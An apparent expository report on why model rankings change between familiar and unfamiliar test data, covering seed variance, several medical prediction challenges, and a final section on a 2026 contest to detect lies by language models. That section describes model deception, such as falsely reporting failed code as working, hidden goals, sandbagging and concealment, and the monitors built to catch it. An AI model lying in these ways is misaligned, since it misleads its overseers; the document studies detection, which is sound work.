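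In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used datasets for groups of dissimilar examples on which the ranking of models reverses. Some groups contained more than half of the dissimilar examples. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the best model on average could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the new data. A search for reversals will exaggerate how common they are, and an organiser can't rank entries fairly on examples chosen because the leaders fail on them. The groups are more useful as suggestions for what to test next. For instance, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs.

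In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compare question-answering models' scores on dissimilar datasets with the models' known failures. They challenge the assumption that the scores reveal those failures.

### One hundred runs of the same model

The experiments so far compared models that differed in design or training. Two models with the same design can also generalise differently, because training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices.

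McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples. On similar data, from a collection called MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

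The dissimilar test, HANS, checks for shortcuts that work well on MNLI. One is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. Under this assumption, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples where this shortcut fails, the 100 copies scored between 5% and 55%, with an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On the subset with subject and object swapped, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Sampling noise could produce a standard deviation of 12 points only if the category had about 14 examples, and HANS has thousands.

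All the copies scored between 93% and 98% on examples where the same shortcut gives the right answer. If these examples and the ones where it fails count equally, as in human_age, the best copy gets at least 74% overall and the worst at most 52%. On the failing examples alone, even the best copy may look unimpressive, because guessing would give 50%. The variation was also specific to certain constructions, and no copy scored above 24% on the cases in HANS where the other two shortcuts fail.

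More training would probably not have made the bad copies generalise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, which found that the copies that generalise and the copies that use the shortcut sit in separate basins of the loss landscape. Training lowers the loss, a measure of error, so it is unlikely to move a copy out of one basin and into the other.

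### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that success on similar data did not reliably predict success on dissimilar data in images, text and medical records. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on similar data. Nothing in the procedure then favours the models that generalise, so which one it returns depends on arbitrary choices.

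Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained with different random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The correlation between the two scores was too weak to distinguish from zero.

Seeds mattered less for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, where the standard deviation across the 50 copies was only 0.2 points. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether errors falling at random among the copies could explain this spread. Random errors would rarely produce so large a spread on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), but could easily produce the one on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.203). The copies therefore differed in how well they handled ObjectNet, though their ranking on similar data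 could have been chance.

For text, they repeated BERT's pretraining five times and trained 20 copies from each version. The 100 copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the copy with the best MNLI score would have barely helped to find one that did well on HANS. The correlation was higher, at about 0.4, for sentences with spelling errors. Scores on different dissimilar tests also tended to correlate only weakly with one another, so an entry that does well on one kind of dissimilar data may have no advantage on another.

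The effect also appears in models close to practical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' AUROC varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The camera test had only 287 images and the standard test had 3,712, but the difference in variation was still statistically significant after they accounted for test size (p = 0.007).

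The seed experiments are compatible with accuracy on the line. A model with 95% accuracy on similar data will usually generalise better than one with 70%, but two models with 95% may differ greatly on dissimilar data. Challenges tend to produce a group of leaders with nearly equal scores on similar data, so the dissimilar part of the test set is probably most useful for choosing among them.

### Judging a model and judging a method

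An entry can therefore generalise because of a lucky seed, which is a different kind of luck from sampling noise. The best BERT copy handles swapped subjects and objects better than the others, and would do so again on new sentences of the same kind. It counts as a generalising entry, and someone who plans to use that exact trained model can rely on the result.

The result is much weaker evidence about the method that produced it. Someone who trains a new copy from the winning team's description will use a new seed, and could get a copy like the one that scored 5%. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a test of one trained model supports claims about that model, not about its design or how it learned.

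Suppose method X averages 10 points more than method Y on dissimilar data, and each has a standard deviation of 12 points between seeds, as in HANS. With one copy of each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points. If the seed effects follow a bell curve, X scores below Y about 28% of the time. A larger test set wouldn't lower that figure, because the calculation already assumes no sampling noise.

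Entrants can also search for a lucky seed, but this gains them little if they see only scores on similar data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on paraphrase recognition. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The standard deviation of test scores was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21, so real differences between the models accounted for about 7% of the variance. For the larger BERT, they accounted for most of it. If a public leaderboard includes dissimilar data, however, a team could train 100 copies, submit them all and keep the best, without changing the method's average.

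### Retraining with several seeds

An organiser who wants to compare methods can ask for training code, train each entry several times and rank the averages. In the example above, ten seeds for each method would reduce the chance that X loses from 28% to about 3%. If r is the number of seeds, σ the standard deviation between them and Δ the difference between the methods, the lead reaches two standard errors at

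r = 8σ² / Δ²

which is about 12 seeds for each method here. The organiser should choose the seeds. If teams submitted five trained copies of their own, they could train 100 and send the best five.

The margin of error has to account for variation in both seeds and test examples. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes the Multi-Bootstrap for this. It draws a random sample of the seeds and a random sample of the test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the methods. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which seeds and examples were used.

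Repeating training with many seeds takes a lot of compute. Ten seeds for each of the top ten teams in the photograph contest with withheld contexts would have required 100 training runs. Repeating only the final stage of training takes less compute, but it misses the differences that come from pretraining, which D'Amour and colleagues found to be substantial. Combining several copies into one entry makes the result depend less on a single seed, but if most copies use the shortcut, the combination probably will too.

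Few studies of large language models repeat training with several seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three seeds, says this is because training is expensive. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports single runs for its main results and repeats some of them three times. For a baseline in that paper, the standard deviations on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming were between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

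Those figures are evidence of stability only on the tests that produced them. BERT's scores were just as stable on MNLI but less stable on HANS. Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the spread. If seed effects follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one.

### What controlled experiments add, and where they are artificial

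Challenges could not have produced most of these results. Each team submits its best few entries, so nobody sees the 99 other seeds or the versions it discarded. Teams also differ in their data preparation, software and computing power, which makes it hard to say why one entry generalised and another didn't. An experimenter can change the seed while keeping everything else fixed, strengthen a shortcut in small steps, and include models that no team would submit.

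The drawback is that the experimenter chooses how the test data differ from the training data. Sentences in HANS follow templates, and a colour that matches the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test is an extreme reversal. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) points out that the shortcuts in popular artificial datasets are simple and change strongly, while those in more natural collections can be subtle and involve many features at once. A method that removes a colour shortcut may not help with a shortcut that comes from a hospital's scanner.

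The size of an artificial effect also depends on the experiment's settings. In the same paper's experiment with coloured digits, a model trained on 500 examples got 69% on dissimilar data, 13 points less than a model that saw the digits in grey. With 2,000 examples, the gap was 3 points. Such an experiment can prove that a failure is possible and show how it arises, but organisers have to score real entries on both kinds of data to learn how often it changes their order.

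## Results from medical challenges with familiar and unfamiliar hospitals

Several medical challenges have scored entries both on patients from hospitals that supplied training data and on patients from other hospitals. In one, the ranking at the unfamiliar hospital was almost unrelated to the ranking at the familiar ones. In another, the two rankings were nearly identical.

### The 2019 sepsis challenge

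Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treating it cost lives. In 2019 PhysioNet, which runs a yearly contest on medical data, asked teams to predict sepsis in intensive-care patients several hours before doctors would recognise it. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe the design. Each patient's record had up to 40 measurements for every hour, such as heart rate, laboratory results and age. Teams received 40,336 labelled records from two American hospital systems, A and B. The organisers held back 24,819 records from A, B and a third system, C, which supplied no training data. (A later paper by the organisers gives 22,761.)

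Each team could have up to 15 entries scored while the contest ran, and saw results for hospital A only. It then nominated one entry, which the organisers ran once on the hidden records from all three hospitals. Of the 104 teams that took part, 88 had an entry that worked.

Hospital B is familiar, but teams got no feedback from its hidden patients, so an entry that had overfitted to the scores from A should do worse at B. Hospital C separately tests whether an entry also works at a new hospital.

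Each entry had to predict, yes or no, whether sepsis was coming for every hour of every record. The organisers wrote their own scoring rule, the utility score. An alarm earned credit if it came between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it, with the most credit at 6 hours before. A false alarm carried a small penalty, and failing to raise one before sepsis carried a penalty that grew from 6 hours before the onset. The organisers rescaled the total so that a perfect entry scored 1 and an entry that never raised an alarm scored 0.

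They also calculated each entry's AUROC, which depends only on how well the entry orders the hours by risk. The table shows the rank correlations between hospitals.

| Hospitals compared | Utility score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both familiar) | 0.949 | 0.973 |
| A and C | −0.033 | 0.938 |
| B and C | 0.013 | 0.947 |

The close agreement between A and B suggests that feedback from A did little to distort the ranking. But a team's utility score at A or B did not predict its utility score at C, although its AUROC at A or B predicted its AUROC at C very well.

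### Why the ordering carried over and the decisions did not

A fixed threshold can fail at a new hospital even if the entry still orders patients well, as in the earlier example of the scanner that halves every score. A simplified version of the utility score shows how costly this can be. Let h be the share of sick hours in which an entry raises an alarm, f the share of healthy hours in which it does so, and π the share of all hours that are sick. If a false alarm costs a fraction c of what a useful alarm earns, the rescaled score is

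score = h − c × f × (1 − π) / π

Suppose 4% of hours are sick and a false alarm subtracts one twentieth of the points that a useful alarm adds. The score is then h − 1.2f, where h is the share of sick hours with an alarm and f is the share of healthy hours with one. An entry that raises an alarm in 60% of sick hours and 20% of healthy ones scores 0.36. Suppose different equipment or habits at a new hospital push all its risk estimates up, so that it raises an alarm in 99% of sick hours and 90% of healthy ones. Its score falls to −0.09. If the estimates follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.78 in both hospitals.

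The score can also fall if sepsis is less common. If 2% of hours are sick instead of 4%, the original 60% and 20% give a score of 0.11, and the AUROC again stays the same. Sepsis developed in 8.8% of the public patients at A and 5.7% of those at B, according to *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019), the manuscript of the main paper. The rate at C may have differed from both.

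The results from C fit this explanation. The rank correlation between AUROC and utility score was 0.79 within hospital A and 0.84 within B, but only 0.05 within C, so entries that were better at ordering the hours did not tend to get higher utility scores there. A negative utility score means that an entry's alarms did more harm than good, because raising no alarms would have scored 0. Only 12 of the 88 entries scored above zero at C, according to the scores in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020). One of the 12 was the organisers' example program, and another had the same scores as the example.

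Reyna and Clifford also combined the entries by vote. At A and B, the vote raised an alarm only if a majority of the selected entries agreed. At C, all but one had to agree, which acts like a higher threshold. The vote did modestly better than the individual entries at every hospital. Votes often do better than their individual members even without a stricter rule, so the improvement at C is only weak evidence that the thresholds had been too low.

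Entries may have failed at C for other reasons. Reyna and colleagues report that entries did especially badly if they had learned one hospital's habits of collecting data. For instance, how often doctors order a blood test may reveal how worried they are about a patient, and doctors at another hospital may order tests more freely. Two hospitals could also give the same patient different labels, because the organisers dated the onset of sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. Reyna and Clifford accept that C may have been too different for any entry to generalise without training data from it.

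The AUROC results make that last possibility less likely, at least for ordering patients. If the labels at C had borne little relation to what the entries had learned, the AUROC ranking should have been scrambled too. But the correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 describe only the order of the entries, and every entry could have lost a lot of AUROC at C without changing it. The 88 entries also ranged from useless to good, which makes a high correlation easier to get, as in the accuracy-on-the-line experiments. The correlation among the top ten might be much lower.

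### What the pooled score did to the choice of winner

The final ranking used a single utility score for all the hidden records. The score adds up the credit from all patients before rescaling, so each hospital's weight is its share of the credit a perfect entry could earn. The published scores imply weights of about 55% for hospital A, 32% for B and 13% for C.

The table shows some of the entries, with their places in the official ranking from PhysioNet.

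| Entry | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Final score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 | 1 |
| Sepsyd | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 | 2 |
| RadAsadi | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.048 | 0.323 | 11 |
| CIS2216 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.193 | 0.155 | 55 |
| Py | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 64 |
| SailOcean | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 | 0.364 | Ineligible |

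The winner had the highest score at both familiar hospitals, A and B, but at the unfamiliar hospital, C, it scored lower than a program that never raises an alarm. It still won because C had a weight of only 13%. With the relative weights of A and B unchanged, Sepsyd would have won if C's weight had been between about 27% and 31%, RadAsadi between about 31% and 60%, and CIS2216 above about 60%. RadAsadi, which came eleventh, would therefore have won with an even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data.

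The small weight on C changed who had the highest score. SailOcean scored slightly below the winner at both A and B, and could overtake it only if C counted for at least 8%. It finished with 0.364 to the winner's 0.360, but PhysioNet didn't rank it because it hadn't met all the conditions of the contest.

Ranking on C alone would have been a mistake. Py scored about 0.76 on the training records but only 0.02 on new patients from the same hospitals, so it had mostly memorised its training data. It would still have come sixth at C, far above the winner. CIS2216 had the best score at C but was much weaker than the leaders at A and B. It may have generalised unusually well or just raised fewer alarms, which would have lowered its score at the familiar hospitals and raised it at C. RadAsadi is the strongest candidate for a generalising entry, since it did fairly well at A and B and stayed above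 zero at C. But it was picked out from 88 entries, and its advantage at C could be due to a lucky choice of threshold.

### The 2025 Chagas challenge

Six years later PhysioNet ran a contest on Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, which Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*. Blood tests can confirm the infection, but many regions where it is common can't test everyone. Teams therefore had to rank patients by their electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, so that the most likely cases could be tested. An entry's score was the share of infected patients who appeared in the top 5% of its list. This rule avoids the threshold problem of 2019 because it always selects the same share of patients, however high or low an entry's risk estimates are. A random list would score 0.05.

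All the hidden data came from three Brazilian sources absent from the training data. One of them, REDS-II, was familiar only in that teams could get feedback on part of it and use that feedback to tune their entries.

| Hidden source | Use | Original recordings | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDS-II | Feedback during the contest | 1,419 | 0.279 |
| REDS-II | Final test | 560 | 0.275 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | Final test | 3,854 | 0.236 |
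| ELSA-Brasil | Final test | 13,739 | 0.100 |

The paper gives the median for the REDS-II final test as 0.0275. This must be a misprint for 0.275, because the paper also describes the change from 0.279 as a drop of 1.4%. A fall to 0.0275 would have been a drop of 90%, to below the score of a random list.

The median on ELSA-Brasil was 64% lower than on the feedback data. Measured from the 0.05 that a random list would get, the loss is even larger, from 0.229 to 0.050, or 78%. There are several candidate explanations:

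- The disease might have been rarer in ELSA-Brasil. The organisers ruled this out by giving all three sources an infection rate of about 2%.
- The labels differ between the training data and the test. Most training labels came from patients' own reports, while all the hidden labels came from blood tests. This could lower scores everywhere, but it can't by itself explain why the three hidden sources differ from one another.
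- The patients differ. More of the infected people in ELSA-Brasil had no symptoms, and their electrocardiograms may show little or nothing. If so, part of the drop reflects a harder task.
- The recording machines and the way staff used them differed in all three sources. SaMi-Trop 3 had similar patients to REDS-II but different machines, and the median there fell by only 15%.

The drop can't be split into 15 points for the machines and the rest for the patients, because ELSA-Brasil used different machines again, and these may have lowered scores more than the ones in SaMi-Trop 3 did. The effects of labels and patients are also hard to separate. People who know that they have Chagas disease may have it in a more advanced form, and another part of the training data consisted entirely of patients whose hearts the disease had already damaged. An entry trained on such cases may have learned to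 recognise heart damage, which many infected people in ELSA-Brasil probably didn't have.

An entry could also improve its fit to the training data by recognising which source a recording came from. One source, with 1,631 recordings, contained only infected patients, who made up about a fifth of all the infected cases. Another, with 21,779 recordings from Germany, contained only people whom the organisers assumed to be healthy. An entry could identify the German recordings by their sampling frequency, which was 500 Hz, compared with 400 Hz in the rest. Recognising these sources would be useless on recordings from the hidden ones. It is not possible to tell from the published scores how many entries relied on it.

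The final ranking averaged the scores on the three test sources, so each counted equally.

| Team | REDS-II | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| DlaskaLabMUI | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 0.283 |
| AIChagas | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.129 | 0.280 |

Almost all of the winner's lead over the second team came from REDS-II, the source on which teams had received feedback. The three teams scored almost the same on ELSA-Brasil, which Reyna and colleagues consider the closest match to a national screening campaign. ELSA-Brasil had about 280 infected patients, so the gap between scores of 0.129 and 0.118 amounts to three patients.

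The REDS-II test is also smaller than it looks. It started with 280 recordings from infected patients and 280 from healthy ones. To bring the infection rate down to 2%, the organisers made slightly altered copies of the healthy recordings, about 48 versions of each, for a total of 13,720 recordings. These copies add almost no independent evidence about which entry is better. If all versions of a recording get similar scores, about 14 healthy recordings with wrongly high scores could fill all 686 places in an entry's top 5%.

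### A contest in which the ranking held

The Digital Mammography DREAM challenge of 2016 and 2017 had the opposite result. Teams had to predict from breast X-rays whether a woman would be diagnosed with cancer within a year. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The training data, feedback and final ranking were all based on examinations of American women from one healthcare provider in Washington state. The organisers then ran the top 20 methods on 166,578 examinations from Sweden, which did not count towards the ranking.

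The rank correlation between the American and Swedish AUROCs was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.00. The best method in the American data was also the best in the Swedish data, with an AUROC of 0.858 in the American data and 0.903 in the Swedish. Adding the Swedish women to the final test would therefore not have changed the winner, whatever weight they were given.

Schaffter and colleagues think that the Swedish cancers were easier to find because women there had waited longer between screenings. A larger share of the cancers was also invasive, 87% compared with 71% in the American test data. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the method suited Swedish women better. In ELSA-Brasil, by contrast, the patients may have made the task harder. An organiser who looked only at the change in score would have overestimated how well the entries generalise from the Swedish results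 and underestimated it from the ELSA-Brasil results.

Agreement was more likely partly because the entries varied widely in quality, as the sepsis entries did. Half of the 31 methods in the final round had an AUROC of 0.611 or less when they used only the latest images, so the top 20 probably included some that were barely better than guessing. Three teams tied for second place, and the correlation is little evidence of whether the Swedish data could have separated them.

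The choice of measure also matters. Schaffter and colleagues also compared the methods by specificity, the share of healthy women whom a method correctly clears, and found a rank correlation of 0.96. But they set each method's threshold separately in each country so that it caught 86.9% of the cancers, and doing this for Sweden required knowing which women there had cancer. A Swedish clinic using the software with its American threshold could have had very different results.

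The mammography and sepsis results therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both contests, the entries that ranked patients best at familiar hospitals also did so at unfamiliar ones. Only the sepsis challenge tested decisions at a threshold fixed in advance, and those decisions failed. Applying the original American thresholds to the Swedish data would show whether the mammography entries had the same problem.

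### A perfect score and third place

Rohr, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring novel algorithms for atrial fibrillation detection*, describe a much smaller contest, which they ran for students at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Seven teams trained programs to recognise atrial fibrillation, a common disturbance of the heart's rhythm, in electrocardiograms. Their 6,000 training recordings came from a handheld device. The course had three test sets:

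- Set B had 2,528 recordings from the same public collection as the training data.
- Set C had 3,652 recordings from another public database.
- Set D had 1,000 recordings from a Czech company, made with portable monitors during patients' daily activities. It was hidden, and it alone decided the ranking.

All scores are F1, the measure used in MIDOG 2022.

| Final place | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|
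| 1 | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.911 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.935 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.938 | 0.803 |
| 6 | 0.894 | 0.989 | 0.725 |
| 7 | 0.993 | 0.935 | 0.554 |

The team with a perfect score on B came third, and the team with the second-best score on B came last. The best team on C came sixth. The rank correlation with D is 0.25 for B and 0.32 for C. With only seven teams, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these figures are compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one.

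The results for B don't show that similar data make a bad test, because B and its labels were public, and Rohr and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to overfitting to it. They also ran the two leading models on a test set from the original contest, which came from the same source as the training data but had never been public. The models scored 0.913 and 0.907, almost the same as on D. For these two models, a hidden test set of similar data would therefore have produced about the same scores as the dissimilar one. No such scores exist for the other five teams, so we can't tell whether hidden similar data would also have shown the weakness of the last-placed team's model.

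### Large changes in rank without a new hospital

In the 2022 PhysioNet challenge on heart murmurs, by contrast, the ranking changed a good deal although nobody had planned a change of source. Murmurs are abnormal heart sounds that can be a sign of disease. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm* (McDonald, Gales and Agarwal, 2024) is the winning team's account. All the recordings came from two screening programmes in Brazil and were made with the same model of electronic stethoscope. Using a single model removed one known shortcut. In the largest dataset of an earlier contest on heart sounds, ill and healthy patients had been recorded with different devices, and entries had learned to recognise the device.

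The organisers released 60% of the data for training, used 10% (about 157 patient visits) for feedback and kept 30% (about 470 visits) for the final test. Teams could submit up to ten times. McDonald and colleagues report that the ranking changed significantly between the feedback data and the final test. They attribute this to teams tuning their entries to the small feedback set.

The two sets also differed by accident. One task was to predict whether a full heart examination would find anything abnormal. The examination had found an abnormality in 38% of the patients in the feedback set and 51% of those in the final test. A random split of the patients would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The scoring rule for this task penalised missed disease heavily, so an entry tuned to the feedback set could have raised too few alarms on the final test. About half of the teams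 did worse on that test than a well-chosen random guess would have.

If half of the final test patients had come from a new hospital, it would have been natural to blame the hospital for the changes in rank. The sepsis challenge guards against this mistake because its organisers could compare A with B before comparing either with C. The correlation of 0.949 between A and B shows that noise and feedback changed the rankings very little, so they can't explain the correlation of −0.033 between A and C. Organisers without a second familiar hospital can get a similar baseline by randomly splitting the hidden similar data and checking how well the rankings from the two halves agree.

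### What a drop between hospitals can establish

In each of these contests, the organisers ran the same finished entry on patients from different places. A large, statistically clear drop in performance at one hospital is therefore solid evidence that the entry works less well there. The managers of hospital C would have been right to reject the winning sepsis program as delivered, whatever the reason for its failure.

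The cause of the drop is much harder to establish, because patients, machines, testing habits and labels all change together. Statistical adjustment can't separate them when there is only one new hospital, and neither can adding more patients from it. More patients would make the estimate for that hospital more precise, but the sample size for a claim about new hospitals in general is the number of hospitals. Hospital C and the Swedish screening programme are one example each, and they suggest different conclusions.

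The entries also differ in many ways at once. RadAsadi filled in missing measurements in two steps and used AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. Nobody reran the entry with only one choice changed, so its good result at hospital C is a reason to test the method again, but not evidence that AdaBoost generalises better.

Organisers can narrow down the explanations after a contest, since they still have the entries and the hidden labels. For sepsis, they could recalculate each entry's utility score at C using whichever threshold suits C best. If this restored the old ranking, the thresholds were the main problem. Otherwise, the cause might be the timing of the alarms, which earns credit in the utility score but doesn't affect AUROC in the same way. For Chagas disease, they could train a model on some of the ELSA-Brasil patients and test it on the others, as Zhang and colleagues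 did with their withheld photographs. A score well above 0.1 would mean the entries had missed signs of infection, but a low score would be hard to interpret, because a few hundred infected patients may be too few to train a good model.

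## Results from a challenge on detecting lies by language models

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) announced a challenge on detecting lies by language models, with $50,000 in prizes, which ran for about a month in summer 2026. Its domains are types of lie rather than hospitals. No test as direct as the blood test for Chagas disease can settle whether a language model is lying, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise.

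### What entrants had to detect

Under the rules, a model lies if it states something it believes is false. The organisers infer its beliefs from what it says consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), the brief for the teams that made the test data, gives the example of a model that reports its code works after the code has failed tests in the same conversation.

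Entrants built detectors that give each reply a score, higher if it is more likely to be a lie. Black-box detectors could read the conversation and question the suspect model, with a smaller language model as a judge. White-box detectors could also use the suspect's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Nine independent teams made the datasets, which is a form of withheld-source design. Their brief was to go beyond Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 labelled replies. The suggested ways to do this were to vary what the lies were about (the world, or the model's own abilities and past actions) and why the model told them (because the prompt encouraged it, or because of its training).

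The challenge ranked detectors by their average AUROC over the hidden datasets, so each dataset counted equally and a detector couldn't raise its score by recognising which dataset a reply came from.

### Which lies were familiar

EleutherAI, a research group that led the leaderboard for most of the contest, lists 23 labelled development datasets from the organisers. The example lies from 21 of them are plain factual falsehoods, such as that Laramie is the capital of Wyoming. Those from the other two are more theatrical, such as that Somalia is a type of pasta. During the contest, teams received scores on two more datasets, Iris and Notus. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten hidden datasets that decided the final ranking.

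| Data | Use | Types of lie | Compared with the development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 development datasets | Training | Almost all false statements of fact | – |
| Iris | Leaderboard | Undisclosed | Probably similar |
| Notus | Leaderboard | Undisclosed | Probably dissimilar |
| Ten hidden datasets | Final ranking | Include hidden goals, invented citations and bluffing in a game | Mostly dissimilar |

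The suspect models came from the same three families throughout, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron. EleutherAI didn't know what Iris and Notus contained, so their places in the table are guesses based on scores. A baseline that queried the judge about each conversation did very well on Iris, as expected if Iris contains factual falsehoods like those in the development data. But the baseline could also have done well because Iris is easy, even if it isn't similar to the development data.

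If the guesses are right, the leaderboard gave equal weight to similar and dissimilar data, while the final test used mostly dissimilar data. In that case, a low final score alone can't show whether a detector worked on familiar lies.

Entrants could train on public data, so which test data counted as dissimilar also depended on the team. For example, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* used both the organisers' development data and an expanded version of Liars' Bench.

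### A leaderboard decided by one dataset

The leaderboard averaged six AUROCs, one for each combination of dataset and model family. The table averages EleutherAI's figures over the three families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

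EleutherAI's black-box entry beat the baseline by about 0.17, and less than 0.003 of that came from Iris. Iris counted for half the score, but no entry could gain more than 0.039 on it, so it could add at most about 0.02 to a lead over the baseline, while Notus could add up to 0.22.

On the last day, the team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both leaderboards, scoring roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. To average 0.97, SAIN's white-box entry must have scored at least about 0.94 on Notus, even if it was perfect on Iris. At least three quarters of its lead over EleutherAI therefore came from Notus.

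Small differences on Iris may also be noise. If a dataset has 200 lies and 200 honest replies, a measured AUROC of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.009. Averaging over three model families reduces the error to about 0.005, which is as large as the black-box entry's lead over the baseline on Iris. Comparing the entry and the baseline on the same replies would reduce the error somewhat.

A nearly solved dataset can't be used to rank the leading entries, but it can still expose bad ones. For example, three baseline detectors that used activations scored just below 0.5 on the Nemotron part of Iris.

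Whether a dataset is nearly solved also depends on the measure. For the first three weeks, the leaderboard used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. By that measure, the baseline judge scored 0.821 on Iris, and EleutherAI's white-box entry scored 0.946. The judge was good at ranking lies above honest replies but poor at yes-or-no decisions. When the organisers switched to AUROC, which measures only the ranking, most of the room for improvement on Iris disappeared.

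Notus became more familiar to teams as the contest went on, because they could submit every 30 minutes. EleutherAI used most of its submissions to test hypotheses about what worked. By the end, a high score on Notus partly reflected what a team had learned from its earlier submissions.

### EleutherAI's own test battery

EleutherAI found that two entries near the top of the leaderboard could differ by a few thousandths in score yet behave very differently on a new type of lie. It therefore built its own test battery, with 28 distributions (sets of replies of different kinds) and 6,168 rows. Some came from public collections, including Liars' Bench, and others were its own. They covered factual lies, secrets, denials of knowledge, deliberate underperformance and concealment by models working on longer tasks.

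That is about 220 rows per distribution. If half are lies, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. This is small enough to reveal a detector that fails badly on one type of lie, but too large to tell two good detectors apart. EleutherAI also tried around 290 versions of its detectors, so the versions that did best on its own tests may have done so partly by luck.

The battery was most informative about linear probes, which are simple classifiers that score a reply by how far its activations lie along one direction. EleutherAI usually found the direction by subtracting the average activations for honest replies from the average for lies. Its probes often did well on the development data, then fell to chance or below on the leaderboard. After the contest, it ran five probes on the battery. All five did very well on some distributions, but each scored lies lower than honest replies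 on at least one other, by a statistically significant margin.

A reversed probe is still informative, because flipping its scores would give an AUROC above 0.5. But the user needs labelled examples of the new lies to know when to flip them. EleutherAI's final white-box entry used only one probe and applied it only to conversations in which the suspect had used tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

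### Results on the hidden data

Cadenza Labs has published results on the hidden data. Al Zami and colleagues compare their own detectors with the 30 published entries in the white-box track but don't name the teams, so their figures don't show whether the leaderboard order held or whether SAIN finished ahead of EleutherAI.

Scores were lower on the eight datasets that Al Zami and colleagues could use, where the top entry averaged 0.868. If the 30 entries include those that led the leaderboard, SAIN's white-box score must have fallen by at least 0.10 and EleutherAI's by at least 0.07.

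The best score on each dataset ranged from 0.610 to 0.992. An entry that matched the best score on every dataset would have averaged 0.901, so the top entry wasn't the best on every type of lie. The two highest scores, 0.992 and 0.986, came from datasets labelled GS, which probably stands for Gender-Secret, a type of lie in Liars' Bench in which a model falsely denies knowing the user's gender. Teams that had trained on Liars' Bench may therefore have been familiar with some of the hidden data.

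The lowest top score, 0.610, was on Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players bluff about their roles. If 30 entries guessed at random on its 400 replies, the best would be expected to score about 0.56, so 0.610 is probably more than sampling noise. But a randomly chosen direction in the activations scores above 0.625 about one time in forty, because it can pick up accidental features of the replies. Differences between entries on this dataset are therefore weak evidence about which ones can detect lies.

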